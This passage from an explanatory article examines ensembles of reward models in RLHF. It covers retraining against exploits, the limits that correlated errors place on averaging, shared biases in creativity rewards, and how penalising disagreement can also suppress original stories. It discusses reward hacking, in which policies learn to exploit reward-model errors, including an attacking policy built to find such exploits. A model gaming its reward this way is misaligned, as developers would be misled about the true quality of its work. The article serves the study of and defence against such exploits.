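The team then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, in which an ordinary response was preferred to an attacking one, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary one. Their peak quality in the gold-model test was only slightly higher, so the method mainly delayed the decline. It also used about three times as much computation.

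Baldo and colleagues had less success when they retrained their counselling reward model on faults found during policy training, because new faults replaced the old ones. The two projects differ in too many ways to say why one worked better. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their search, which looks for responses that two reward models score differently, misses any exploit that both score highly.

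### How much averaging can remove

The value of another reward model depends on how far its errors resemble those of the models already in the ensemble. Suppose each of $k$ models makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of their average then has the variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

More models shrink the second term towards zero, but the first term doesn't depend on $k$. The square root gives the typical size of the error, which the table shows as a percentage of a single model's:

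| Correlation | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 45% | 22% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81% | 66% | 58% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 89% | 82% | 79% | 77% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

If the reward models' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, averaging five models still leaves 82% of a single model's error, and adding more models cannot reduce it below 77%.

Selection makes the difference larger. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) studies a policy that writes $K$ responses, from which the ensemble picks the one with the highest average score. If the errors are light-tailed and the average error has variance $v$, the ensemble overrates its choice by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average. Five models with independent errors could choose among about a million responses before their bound matched that of a single model choosing among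 16. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, five models reach that bound at 59 responses, and an unlimited number of models would reach it at about 102.

Measured correlations between models' errors are high enough to reduce the benefit of combining them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so by the formula above, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the majority vote was right 77.7% of the time and the best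 single model 84.2%.

Choosing better models may not help, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, as do models from the same developer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, as an ensemble grows, training approaches the policy that the true reward would produce, provided the members' errors average out to zero. If the members share a bias, training instead approaches the policy that the biased reward would produce.

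The scores alone also cannot show whether the models share an error. Suppose five models all give a story a 5. The story may deserve a 5, or it may deserve a 2 and every model overrates it by 3 points. The scores are the same in both cases, with zero disagreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds in general, so finding shared errors requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as judgments from human readers.

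Their comparison of six combining rules found no clear winner. With five reward models choosing among 32 answers to mathematics problems, none of the other rules reliably chose better answers than the plain mean. However, the model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so a better rule's advantage would have been hard to detect.

The rule for combining rewards can matter more in training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model on medical questions with two judges that scored answers against a rubric. The model scored 0.338 on HealthBench when trained with the better judge alone, but 0.307 when trained with the average of both. For the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most, the researchers then replaced the reward with the average for the answer's group, so that training neither encouraged nor discouraged those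 answers. This raised the score to 0.347. They tried several thresholds for disagreement and reported the best result, so the small lead over the better judge alone may be partly luck. Their full method, which also gives more weight to a judge that is confident in its rating, reached 0.364, but one of its two training judges, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the benchmark.

### Reward models with the same taste

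None of these experiments used a reward for creativity, but there are good reasons to expect reward models for creativity to have highly correlated errors. Some of a reward model's errors come from the random seed or the order of the training data, and an ensemble can average these out. Others come from the people or the AI model that supplied the judgements, and every reward model trained on those judgements learns them.

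Five reward models trained on LitBench would all learn from the same Reddit votes. If those voters overrate dark wit or cosmic stakes, changing the random seed won't correct the bias. Five copies of Edu-RM would likewise all learn GPT-5's judgments of which lessons are creative. Pretraining each copy separately would vary their individual errors, but they would still learn from the same labels. Jia and colleagues describe a bias towards long responses and added self-praise as a general problem with reward models for writing, so both are likely candidates for a shared error.

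Baldo and colleagues used a single reward model for their stories, so nobody knows whether an ensemble would have prevented the spread of "galactic". Researchers could test this fairly easily by scoring the same stories with several reward models trained on LitBench and several trained on other readers' choices. If only the original model favoured the "galactic" stories, an ensemble could have helped. If all the LitBench models favoured them, the cause would lie in the votes or in what the models have in common. Even an ensemble that helped could not penalise repetition across stories, because it too would score them one at a time.

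Judges may also share a tendency to avoid the top scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge made largely the same errors. It lists this tendency as one of several possible causes, which its data could not separate. If every judge on a creativity panel had this tendency, they would all underrate the best stories.

Training the reward models on the judgements of different groups, for instance Reddit readers, screenwriters and teachers, would make their errors less correlated. But some of their disagreements would not be errors, because a teacher and a screenwriter can want different things from a story and both be right. The mean then rewards a compromise, and the worst-case rule rewards whatever the least satisfied group finds acceptable, which may well be a bland story.

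### Caution and originality

Penalising disagreement could therefore also penalise original work. Reward models tend to disagree about responses unlike their training data, and an original story is unlike most of that data. Suppose five models give such a story scores of 6, 5, 4, 1 and 0. Its mean is 3.2, higher than the 2.0 of the good story in the first table. But its lowest score is 0, compared with 1 for the good story, and its score after the variance penalty is 0.5, compared with 1.8. The two rules that protected best against exploits would both train the policy to write the more ordinary story.

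This is an inference, since none of the studies described here measured how an ensemble treats original writing. The nearest evidence is from Bukharin and colleagues, who correlated the disagreement between two reward models with a gold model's scores. The correlation was −0.05 for ordinary responses, so a penalty on disagreement would mostly have added noise. It was −0.70 for responses from their attacking policy, so strong disagreement was a good sign of low quality. But they had trained that policy to write text that one model scored high and the other scored low, not to write excellent unusual stories. The result therefore shows that disagreement can identify exploits, but not that it can distinguish them from original work.

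Penalising stories that the reward models disagree about could still be worthwhile on average. If 19 in 20 of those stories are defective and one is brilliant, the penalty raises the average quality of what the policy writes, but it also removes the brilliant one. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the model is for. The penalty makes more sense for a tutor, because a garbled lesson does a child more harm than an ordinary one. It makes less sense for a novelist looking for ideas, who can throw away the 19 bad ones.

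*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes a version of best-of-n that subtracts a penalty from a response's score when the score is uncertain because the response is atypical. DivPO, which Lanchantin and colleagues used to increase variety, instead selects the most unusual of the high-scoring responses for the model to learn from. The first method would therefore penalise many of the responses that DivPO selects.

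Probability theory doesn't settle the matter in favour of caution either. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that one Bayesian treatment of an uncertain reward $r$ replaces it with

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient. This is never lower than the average reward, and it is higher whenever the reward is uncertain. If a story is equally likely to deserve a 0 or a 4 and $\beta$ is 1, its effective reward is 3.3, well above the average of 2. The same uncertainty would lower the story's reward under a variance penalty. A policy trained this way would take more chances on unusual stories, and would also be easier to mislead with exploits.

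Leaving disputed responses out of the update, as Liu, Harrington and colleagues did, avoids discouraging an original story that divides the reward models, but it also prevents the policy from learning from that story. Developers could instead send such stories to human readers and add their verdicts to the training data. But in a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving, which Afrin and Shihab cite, choosing comparisons for people to label by how much an ensemble disagreed worked no better than choosing them at random. A random sample also includes some of the stories that every model overrates, which a search for disagreement would miss.
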